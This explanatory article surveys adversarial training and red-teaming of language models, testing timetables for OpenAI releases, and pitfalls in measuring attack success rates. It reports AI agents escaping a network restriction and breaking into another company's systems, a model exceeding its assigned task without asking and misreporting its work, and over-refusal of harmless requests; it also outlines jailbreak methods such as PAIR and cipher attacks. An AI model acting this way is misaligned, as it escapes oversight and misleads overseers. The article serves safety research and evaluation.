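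The average reward is 0.25, so each of the two good runs is 0.75 above average and each of the other six is 0.25 below. For every piece of text the model wrote, including its decisions to use a tool, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of that piece. It then changes the weights so that the pieces in the good runs become more likely and those in the others less likely. Bullwinkel and colleagues use an algorithm of this general type. One update has a small effect, so perhaps three of the next eight runs succeed.

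The same batch contains thousands of other tasks, including some in which the user really wants the assistant to send a list to a supplier or follow the instructions in an email. Without these, the assistant might learn never to send attachments. After many updates the original footer stops working, and the attacker has to find another attack, perhaps using a calendar invitation.

### Changing what happens inside the model

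As a model processes text, each of its layers produces numbers called activations, which represent the model's intermediate results. Latent adversarial training attacks these activations instead of the prompt. For a harmful request, a program searches for a change to the activations that makes the harmful answer likely, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a safe answer despite the change. The search is quick because nobody has to find a prompt that would cause the change, but the change may not match anything a real attacker could bring about by typing.

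Groups led by Stephen Casper and Abhay Sheshadri introduced the method in 2024, and Casper's group used it against failures the developer had not foreseen. Sheshadri's group found that models stayed more useful if training kept the full set of probabilities they assign on harmless text close to the original model's. Hu and colleagues adopted this technique.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues also introduced in 2024, use no attacks in training at all. They start from examples of harmful output, on the reasoning that many different prompts can lead to the same harmful answer. Training compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self:

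- On harmful text, it measures the similarity between the two models' activations and pushes it down to zero, so that the new activations have nothing in common with the old ones.
- On harmless text, it keeps the two sets of activations as close together as possible.

The first part starts with all the weight, and half of it gradually shifts to the second part. If an attack gets the finished model to start a harmful answer, the model no longer has the activations it would need to continue, so it tends to produce nonsense or refuse.

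In the original paper, harmful compliance by Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over all the tests, including requests with no attack. The model lost almost nothing on standard tests of ability. Soon afterwards, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported that a few simple changes to an attack on the embeddings raised its success rate against these models to 100%. This attack requires access to the weights, so the result did not show that ordinary prompts would work.

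Attacks in ordinary text have since beaten both methods too. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested released versions of several trained models on 100 harmful requests with five kinds of attack:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Requests on which at least one attack worked | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard model | 100% | 80% |
| Latent adversarial training | 96% | 53% |
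| Circuit breakers | 98% | 79% |
| Inpainting prompts and altered embeddings, from Hu and colleagues | 47% | 42% |
| Self-distillation, from Akhondzadeh and colleagues | 8% | 44% |

The first column is a harsh measure because one success in many attempts counts against the model. Latent adversarial training, for example, reduced the success of GCG from 59% to 11%, and circuit breakers reduced it to zero, but inpainting still succeeded against each of them on 92% of requests. The model in the last row has an advantage because Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained it on all the kinds of attack they tested, though with different requests. The circuit-breaker model's good score on harmless requests means little because XSTest was part of its training data.

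Hu and colleagues had earlier found almost the same overall failure rates for the two older methods, at 94% each. Their own model had a failure rate of 36% in their tests and 47% in the later ones. Much of the difference comes from the PAIR attack, which succeeded on 8% of requests in their version and 38% in the later one.

Liu and colleagues found that latent adversarial training made Llama 3.1 8B almost perfectly safe on their tests but cut its compliance with XSTest's harmless requests from 92% to 0.4%. On a Qwen model, compliance fell only to 55%. The method doesn't always do this much damage, but it needs careful tuning. Circuit breakers preserved the Qwen model's abilities but hardly improved its safety.

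### Safe completions and borderline requests

A model that has learned only when to refuse has to guess what the user intends. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance when it was phrased in neutral engineering language, but flatly refused a request for the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

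OpenAI trained GPT-5 differently, with what it calls safe completions. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for helpfulness and for safety, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies the two:

*reward = helpfulness × safety*

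In an invented example, a detailed answer to the fireworks question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. An answer that leaves out the figures but points to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.7. Training therefore rewards the model for being as helpful as it safely can. Minor violations get an intermediate safety score, so training also discourages serious mistakes more than slight ones.

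OpenAI had to rewrite its policy on illegal activity to make this work. The criterion used to be whether the user was seeking advice on wrongdoing, and is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model can now describe in general terms how car thieves operate, but should still refuse someone who has announced a plan to hurt people. The change should also help against jailbreaks, since disguising a request doesn't make the answer less dangerous.

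To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions, with everything else the same. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and four answers to each. The safe-completion version was safer on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on plainly malicious and plainly harmless ones. It was also more helpful, although they measured helpfulness only on answers the grader judged safe.

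Whichever reward the developer uses, the harmless requests in training have to include some that look dangerous. If they are all ordinary conversation, a model can learn to treat every mention of killing as a threat and still chat normally about holidays. This seems to have happened to the Qwen model that Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained with only ordinary conversation as its harmless prompts. After five rounds, it refused 68% of the XSTest questions that used a word with both a harmless and a violent meaning in its harmless sense, up from 8%. It called stopping a Python program inappropriate, then gave the commands to do it. Its score on a standard knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

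For Llama, the researchers replaced half of the 1,000 harmless prompts with ones that resemble harmful requests. The final model complied with 44% of XSTest, against 31% for Qwen, though the two runs differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues' Qwen 14B did much better, keeping its compliance at 96%, probably in part because its attacker kept inventing new harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Private reasoning before each answer may also help. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B by self-play without it, the model complied with 53% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, compared with 94% for the full method.

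### How much data and computation

The published experiments are fairly small. Liu and colleagues used 26,000 prompts for reinforcement learning and 30,000 examples for training on ordinary conversation. With the conversation examples, a self-play run on Llama 3.1 8B took about three and a half hours, almost exactly as long as training on fixed attacks. Without them, self-play took nearly 50% longer than training on fixed attacks, because the model had to write new attacks during training.

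Even a small set of attacks to train on can take a lot of work to find. Hu and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts to get their 1,600 training examples. Akhondzadeh and colleagues started from 100 harmful behaviours, but evaluated about 228,000 attempts in each round of Llama's training.

Companies search on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that an automatic search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, took more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single A100. That figure doesn't include the training that followed. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), points out that each new model has to be fine-tuned separately.

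## How long does the work take, and what does it cover?

OpenAI's automatic search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 would have taken about 80 years on a single processor. The private organisations that attacked the model before its release had just over five weeks. The first figure is computing time and the second is calendar time, so neither can be calculated from the other. Press reports on testing usually give only the number of days or months, but hours of human work, computing time and the number of attacks also matter.

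### Four measures of testing

How long a given amount of computing takes depends on how many processors the developer runs at once. The search that OpenAI ran on GPT-5.6 would take about four weeks on 1,000 A100s, or about three days on 10,000.

People can also spend few hours on a test that lasts for months. For the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the outside experts who had attacked GPT-4. The experts each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 or so experts worked within that range, they spent between 500 and 2,000 hours altogether, at a cost of perhaps $50,000 to $200,000. One person works roughly 2,000 hours in a year. A tester who has a new model for a single week could therefore spend as long on it as the busiest GPT-4 expert did,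 but couldn't come back later to try a retrained version.

The number of attacks varies just as much. In the 2025 competition on prompt injections, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts in three weeks. The experts who tested GPT-4 could have sent no more than 120,000 prompts, even at one a minute. But more attempts don't necessarily mean wider coverage, because an entrant in a competition can send the same trick hundreds of times with small changes. A single question from a chemist may expose a failure that nobody else would recognise.

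A count of testing days can easily leave out the time spent on preparation. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network to measure hacking ability. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, broke in on its first attempt. It succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of about 15 hours. Done one after another, those runs would take roughly a week, compared with five months to build the network.

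### The timetables

The table covers several OpenAI models, along with GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI used in training GPT-5.6.

| Model or project | Dates | Time or effort | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Finished training in August 2022, released 14 March 2023 | Six months of alignment work; about 50 outside experts, 10 to 40 hours each | Red teaming, retraining, capability evaluation, automated tests, monitoring for abuse |
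| o3 | Released April 2025 | Days for some testers | Safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous abilities |
| GPT-5.6 | Private testing from 3 June 2026, released 9 July 2026 | Four organisations for just over five weeks; more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search | Red teaming of the model together with its classifiers |
| GPT-Red | Announced 15 July 2026 | About six months of building stronger and stronger attackers | Generating attacks and training production models on them |
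| GPT-6 Astra | Released September 2026 | Several weeks of delays, with some training paused for two weeks | Securing the training environment, alignment training, red teaming |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026, shelved in September | Internal tests before release | Whether the model stays within its authorisation and reports its actions accurately |

These periods contain different kinds of work, so the table can't show whether testing has become longer or shorter overall.

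### What filled GPT-4's six months

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. "Training" here presumably means pretraining, since the company kept changing the model afterwards. From early August, OpenAI worked on both the model and its release plan. This included expert tests, automated tests, changes to the model, and measures outside the model, such as monitoring for abuse.

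Fortune (2023) described the six months as fine-tuning for ease of use as well as safety. OpenAI's launch post credited lessons from ChatGPT, but these can have influenced only about the second half of the work, because ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The six months probably cover most of OpenAI's work to turn GPT-4 into a product, and the outside experts' attacks took up a small part of that time.

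The experts did cover a wide range of subjects. OpenAI recruited mainly from 13 fields, including chemistry, nuclear risks, economics, law, education and healthcare. If the experts had divided their hours evenly, each field would have received between 40 and 150 hours. Murgia reports that Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor, got the model to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. Murgia also reports that Roya Pakzad, who works on technology and human rights, found that the model made up more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English.

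The testing also had gaps that more hours from the same group would not have fixed. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and were often highly educated. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester.

### Why testers of o3 complained

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its new model o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the comparison and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. People involved also complained that the tests were less thorough and lacked resources, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

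OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That same month, when it announced new rules for models with dangerous abilities, OpenAI said it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, some of which didn't require a major new training run. It said experts would still carry out "deep dives".

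Comparing GPT-4's six months with o3's few days exaggerates how much testing time has shrunk. The six months included retraining and product work, whereas the few days were the time evaluators had with the model. A developer can spend far longer preparing a model than any one tester spends attacking it, as the hours worked by GPT-4's expert testers show.

The critics still had a good point about dangerous abilities. To measure how much a model could help someone develop a biological weapon, evaluators may need a specially built dataset, outside experts and a version of the model fine-tuned for the task. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had done such testing only on older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, gave a result for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o but none for newer models.

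Automated testing works well for checking whether a new model repeats known failures, because a program can run thousands of old test prompts in a few hours. It works less well when the model has new abilities and someone first has to work out what to test. A few days may be plenty of time to check for known failures but far too little to test new abilities.

### The GPT-5.6 campaign

The four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, 36 days before its public release. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks in cybersecurity and biology. An attack counted only if it produced forbidden answers to several different requests, and testers judged the answers by fixed criteria. OpenAI then tried these attacks on longer tasks, such as those in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity problems that a model works through with tools. It considered jailbreaks that worked on these longer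 tasks the most important to block.

The testers combined human expertise with automated methods. OpenAI had worked with the organisations over many launches, and their staff already knew its models and rules. They had therefore done part of the preparation for these five weeks while testing earlier models.

They also had much better access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave them a programming interface that behaved like the product but showed how the classifiers had labelled each message. They could read the reasoning of the safety monitor, a second model that decides whether to block an answer. UK AISI, which tested the safeguards separately, had similar access and the exact wording of the policies. It often developed jailbreaks within hours.

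Testers with this kind of access could easily achieve more in five weeks than they would in five months without it. If a message fails and the tester sees only an error, they have to guess whether the model refused, a classifier flagged one word, or the monitor detected the purpose of the request. Finding out may take dozens of attempts. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning can address the problem in the next attempt.

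Much of this work concerned the safeguards around the model. OpenAI used the private testers' findings to improve its policies and system-level safeguards while they were still testing, and reports that it mitigated all of the findings before launch. The automated search also targeted the model and its safeguards together. With blocking switched off, the best universal jailbreak it found let GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in the family, solve 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks. Without the jailbreak, the model solved 83.6%. The same attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks when OpenAI first tried it with blocking switched on, and on none after further changes.

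Blocking accounts for most of the difference between a successful and an unsuccessful attack here. OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, separately from the classifiers, so that the two would be less likely to fail on the same attacks. The 36 days measure the private testing of the whole system, so they are a poor guide to how long the model's adversarial training took.

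Another reason for caution is that a release date can depend on things other than red teaming. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government had asked for a limited preview to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. Some of the wait before 9 July may therefore have been unrelated to red teaming.

### Which version the testers attacked

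The Decoder also mentions a complaint that OpenAI tested checkpoints it was still developing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were almost identical to the models it released.

A developer can change a model's refusals late in its development, although nearly identical models will often behave alike. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that it adjusted both GPT-6.2 models' refusal boundaries after noticing that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. A released model may therefore behave better or worse than it did in tests run before such an adjustment.

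Testing only the final checkpoint is also a problem, because if a tester finds a serious failure and the company retrains the model to correct it, the result is a new checkpoint that nobody has attacked. It is more practical to test early enough to fix any failures, then attack the model again after the last change. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-4, when its own staff attacked the launch version after the outside experts had tested earlier ones.

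OpenAI planned a more systematic version for GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes regression tests that repeat every jailbreak from earlier testing periods to check that none works again. The company was also running a new round of red teaming with its latest automated attackers, which had at least some chance of finding weaknesses introduced by the most recent training.

Even after the last checkpoint, a developer may offer the same weights with different safeguards. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available only to certain organisations, mainly ones Anthropic has verified. A red team that fails to get past Fable's filters learns little about what a dishonest employee at one of these organisations could do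 with Mythos.

### Why the work has no single start or end

OpenAI's adversarial training now runs across several models. According to the *GPT-Red* announcement, OpenAI spent about six months, up to July 2026, developing the attackers it has used in training since GPT-5.3. It had therefore started developing them months before outside organisations began testing GPT-5.6 in June. OpenAI gave the same length of time for GPT-4, but the newer figure covers developing attackers for a series of models.

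Testing also has to begin before a model is ready for release if the model could cause harm during development. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous ability, even if the company has no plans to release it. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, because of its hacking abilities.

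In July 2026, before Astra came out, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, along with other advanced training. The company used the time to isolate its training systems better, extend its monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It also red-teamed its research environments, according to its statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

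OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It restarted the large run on 28 August. In a post that month, OpenAI reported that many other jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that safety and alignment work had priority. These delays served safety, but they included a lot of engineering unrelated to attacking the model, so their total length overstates the time spent on testing.

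A pause can stop testing too, which lengthens the timetable without giving testers more time with the model. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be working offline during training got around a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the run ended about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools.

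Attacks and repairs continue after release, although the release date is a sensible endpoint for comparing launches. Users try things that testers didn't. Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, told the Financial Times that systems behave differently once they are in use. OpenAI planned to keep its automated red teaming of GPT-5.6 running after launch, and outside assessments were also continuing. For Astra, OpenAI has a team on call day and night to investigate new jailbreaks.

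Regulation is also pushing developers to document this longer process. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including during development and after release. These assessments can draw on test results, outside experts, monitoring and investigations of serious incidents.

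Frequent releases make overlapping work hard to avoid. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released major models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin. OpenAI's release came about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A company that releases models this often could not spend six months on each in turn, so it has to reuse attackers, tests and testers from one model to the next.

### The release that OpenAI called off

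Test failures late in development can stop a planned release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some internal tests the model failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its assigned task without asking and, according to Mint, sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

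This failure differed from a jailbreak because the agent exceeded its authority while carrying out an ordinary request, without anyone tricking it. A red team that only tried to extract forbidden information could have missed the problem, however many months it had.

The failure may also have been connected to an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits. An agent has to get past some obstacles to be useful, but once it has learned to do so, it may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

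OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November, and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. The extra weeks don't seem to have solved the whole problem. In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This comparison doesn't include GPT-6.1 Astra, the version OpenAI shelved, so GPT-6.2 Astra could still be more honest about its work than that version. OpenAI may also have used the time for more than repairing GPT-6.1 Astra.

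### Does more testing time lead to better behaviour?

The most direct evidence comes from people who tested GPT-4 over several months. Lauren Kahn, who examined whether the model could help with cyberattacks on military systems, was surprised at first by how detailed its instructions were. She and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer during the testing. OpenAI was using their findings to retrain the model at the time, so the testing probably contributed to the improvement.

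But Pakzad, whom Murgia also interviewed, still found obvious stereotypes about marginalised groups in later versions. Months of work may therefore have helped a lot with one kind of failure and little with another. Jakub Pachocki, one of GPT-4's developers, also told Fortune that part of the model's improved accuracy seemed to come from its larger size and additional pretraining data.

OpenAI describes its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release. Attackers who faced the model without its full safeguards had about as much success as they had against GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's tests of the model's own answers to the most serious biology prompts, the share that were not unsafe fell slightly, from 95.8% to 94.3%. The model also refused fewer harmless biology requests, down from 8.3% to 1.1%, so OpenAI may have accepted a small loss of safety in return for a more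 useful model. On cybersecurity prompts from real use, its safety score rose from 92.8% to 98.1%.

These mixed results mean that a large testing effort can leave the model's own behaviour much the same if the developer uses the findings elsewhere. Much of the testing went into the classifiers and the monitor, which the results don't cover, so it wasn't necessarily wasted.

None of these cases compares the same model after a short and a long period of testing. Laboratory experiments come closer to that comparison, but they count rounds of attack and retraining instead of days. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3 8B, extra rounds kept helping until the seventh, but with a cruder training method, three rounds were enough to cause severe over-refusal. A developer with a few extra weeks would probably gain more from another cycle of attacking, retraining and checking for over-refusal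 than from having testers spend longer on the same checkpoint.

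## How is a fall in harmful output measured?

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, this means the model did better on tests that somebody built. In adversarial testing, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour. The rate depends on the harmful requests the testers choose, the attack they use, the number of attempts they allow and the grader that judges the answers. If two tests differ in any of these, the same model can have very different rates.

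### Attack success rate

Researchers often count requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common definition for *n* harmful requests, with up to *K* answers to each:

*attack success rate = (requests with at least one answer that the grader marks as harmful) ÷ n*

Other evaluations count individual attempts, which can give a very different figure. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of 100 requests, and the grader marks 30 of the 1,000 answers as harmful, spread across 12 requests. The rate is 3% per attempt but 12% per request. In the 2025 competition on prompt injection, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but it failed at least once in about a third of the scenarios.

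The choice of requests matters because models handle some far more reliably than others. OpenAI added a harder set of tests once its models scored too well on the old ones for the results to be informative. The new tests use difficult conversations from ChatGPT and are built around cases that its existing models handled badly. GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content in about 5% of the new tests for such content, whereas OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07% in ordinary conversations.

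Choosing prompts this way can also favour a new model, because the prompts are concentrated where the older models were weak. A new model with different weaknesses could score better on them even if it failed just as often overall.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

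*1 − (1 − p)^k*

When *p* is 0.05%, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds on average, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. The table compares this with a model whose chance of failing on each attempt is a tenth as large.

| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.005% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

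If training reduces *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to a tenth of its previous value, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance of success. But testers who allow 10,000 attempts would report that the attacker's success rate fell from 99% to 39%, while testers who allow 100 would report a fall from 5% to 0.5%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Some requests are much easier to get answered than others, so an average can be misleading. Suppose the chance of success per attempt is 0.5% for one request in ten and zero for the rest. The average is still 0.05%, but after 1,000 attempts at each request, the attacker will have succeeded on only about 10% of them, not the 39% expected if every request had the same chance. Attackers also learn from failures, which can make later attempts more likely to succeed. A developer may also close the attacker's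 account long before the thousandth attempt.

A single refusal doesn't show that a model will always refuse a harmful request, even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open model from Meta. None of the answers counted as harmful when they collected one per request. When they collected 100 per request, with the same wording and ordinary settings, a language-model grader counted at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests.

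Repeated attempts also increase the effect of the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful, a model that always refuses will appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests after 100 independent attempts at each. Some of the answers in the Llama 2 experiment were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so the true figure may be lower than half.

### One attack with many settings

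An attack's success rate can also depend on details that its name doesn't specify. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) cites an attack called CodeAttack, which disguises harmful requests as programming tasks. Its success rate against Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, was 24% when the task was in Python and 74% when it was in Go. Reporting only one of these figures would give a poor idea of what the attack could do.

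Maple and colleagues therefore tried two attacks with many settings, on 100 harmful requests each. One was PAIR, the rewriting attack that R2D2 had resisted poorly. The other was bijection learning, which teaches the model an invented code and then sends the request in that code.

| Attack and model | Settings tried | Best setting | Average setting | Requests on which any setting worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
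| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 36 | 81% | 16% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 17% | 3% | 43% |

They recommend that researchers publish all three rates. The average shows whether the best result is typical, and the last column shows how many requests are vulnerable to an attacker who keeps changing the settings. Some of the gap between the best setting's rate and the rate in the last column probably comes from repetition alone, because each new setting is another attempt.

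If a developer trains a model on attacks made with the best setting, that setting may stop working while others still succeed, so the best setting against the new model may differ from the best one against the old model. A fair test of the effect of training therefore gives the attacker the same opportunity to search for good settings against each model.

The number of attempts and the settings can even change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, another old open model. One kept rewriting the request, and the other wrapped it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting attack was ahead by 32 percentage points when it could use up to 25 answers and the story attack could use only one. When each could use at most five, the story attack was ahead by 50 points. The researchers also changed how the rewriting attack searched, so the number of answers may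 not explain the whole reversal.

### When the grader is wrong

The simplest grader searches an answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues compared this method with a trained classifier and with a language model, Qwen3. They had Qwen3 rate how specific and how convincing each answer was, from 1 to 5, and combined the ratings:

*score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8*

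A refusal scores 0, and an answer counts as harmful if it scores above 0.5. For example, ratings of 4 and 3 give 0.625, which counts, but two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5, which doesn't.

One of the attacks translated requests into less common languages. The phrase search counted 96.0% of attempts as successful, while Qwen3 counted 2.7%. In a check of 50 answers from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor harmful information.

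The graders' results also differed in less predictable ways. For the science-fiction attack, the classifier gave a success rate of 0%, while Qwen3 gave 37.3%. Without reliable human judgements of the same answers, it isn't clear which was more accurate.

A small grading error can look like a large difference between models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) searched answers for refusal phrases and found that attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 40.8% against the newer Llama 3.1 8B. But their list of phrases used straight apostrophes, and Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones, so the search missed at least 49 refusals among that model's 250 answers and counted them as successful attacks. This accounts for most of the gap. When a language model graded the answers instead, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

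With the second grader, Niloy and Rahaman counted an answer as harmful even if it gave only some harmful content with heavy caveats. By that rule, attacks that disguised the text of a request, for instance with a cipher, succeeded 62.3% of the time, but the grader rated only 7.1% of the answers as fully harmful. They had not yet checked the grader against reliable human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm.

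Grading errors are easy to mistake for effects of training, because training changes how a model words its answers. For example, OpenAI's safe completions can leave out dangerous details without using a stock refusal phrase. A grader that searches for such phrases would count many of these answers as successful attacks, so the measured attack success rate could rise even as the model became safer.

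Language models grade answers better than phrase searches do, but they also make mistakes. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has warned that they may give higher ratings to longer answers or to models from their own developer. They may also rate an answer as safe because it includes a warning, even if harmful information follows.

### Relative and absolute changes

The 82% reduction that OpenAI reported from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is relative. It could mean a fall from 50% to 9%, which is 41 percentage points, or from 0.5% to 0.09%, which is 0.41 points.

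Relative changes can also make a small increase sound alarming. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would be 40% more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, or two more in every 10,000. A service that sent 100 million replies a day would still produce 20,000 more such replies daily, so readers need the original rate and the amount of use to judge how much a change matters.

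Small tests add another uncertainty. One defence that Niloy and Rahaman tested, a standing reminder to refuse harmful requests, cut attack success against Mistral 7B from 50% to 10%, but they used only 20 prompts, so this was a fall from ten successful attacks to two. Even in 100 independent attempts, a model with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of showing no failures.

### How often harm occurs in ordinary use

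An attack success rate doesn't measure how often a model will misbehave with its real users, because most of them aren't attacking it. OpenAI now estimates this with deployment simulation, which replays past conversations using a new model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the method as an addition to red teaming and other tests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and language-model graders count the known kinds. For each kind, the forecast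 rate is the share of replies that a grader marks as bad. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seem to have happened because the replay didn't reproduce ChatGPT's real environment closely enough.

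The method was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. It got the direction right for 12 of the 13 kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with seven for OpenAI's difficult test prompts. But its forecasts of the actual rates for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. They were better than this assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, though a developer can't know in advance which categories those will be.

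For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a median error of only 1.2×. It calculated this by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 and comparing the result with what had actually happened. The low error shows that the replay had become fairly realistic, but it doesn't measure how accurate the forecast for GPT-5.6 was.

Models are also much less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests. But replaying conversations is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The method also reuses messages that people wrote to the old model, so it can't show how an attacker would respond to the new one. Developers therefore still need attack tests for rare and deliberate misuse. The study also left out business customers, API traffic and users who had not allowed OpenAI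 to use their data to improve its models.

### Why harmless requests belong in the test

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Testers therefore also need to send harmless requests and count how many the model answers. Niloy and Rahaman did not measure how often their standing reminder made models refuse harmless requests, so it may have helped the models recognise attacks or just made them refuse more of everything.

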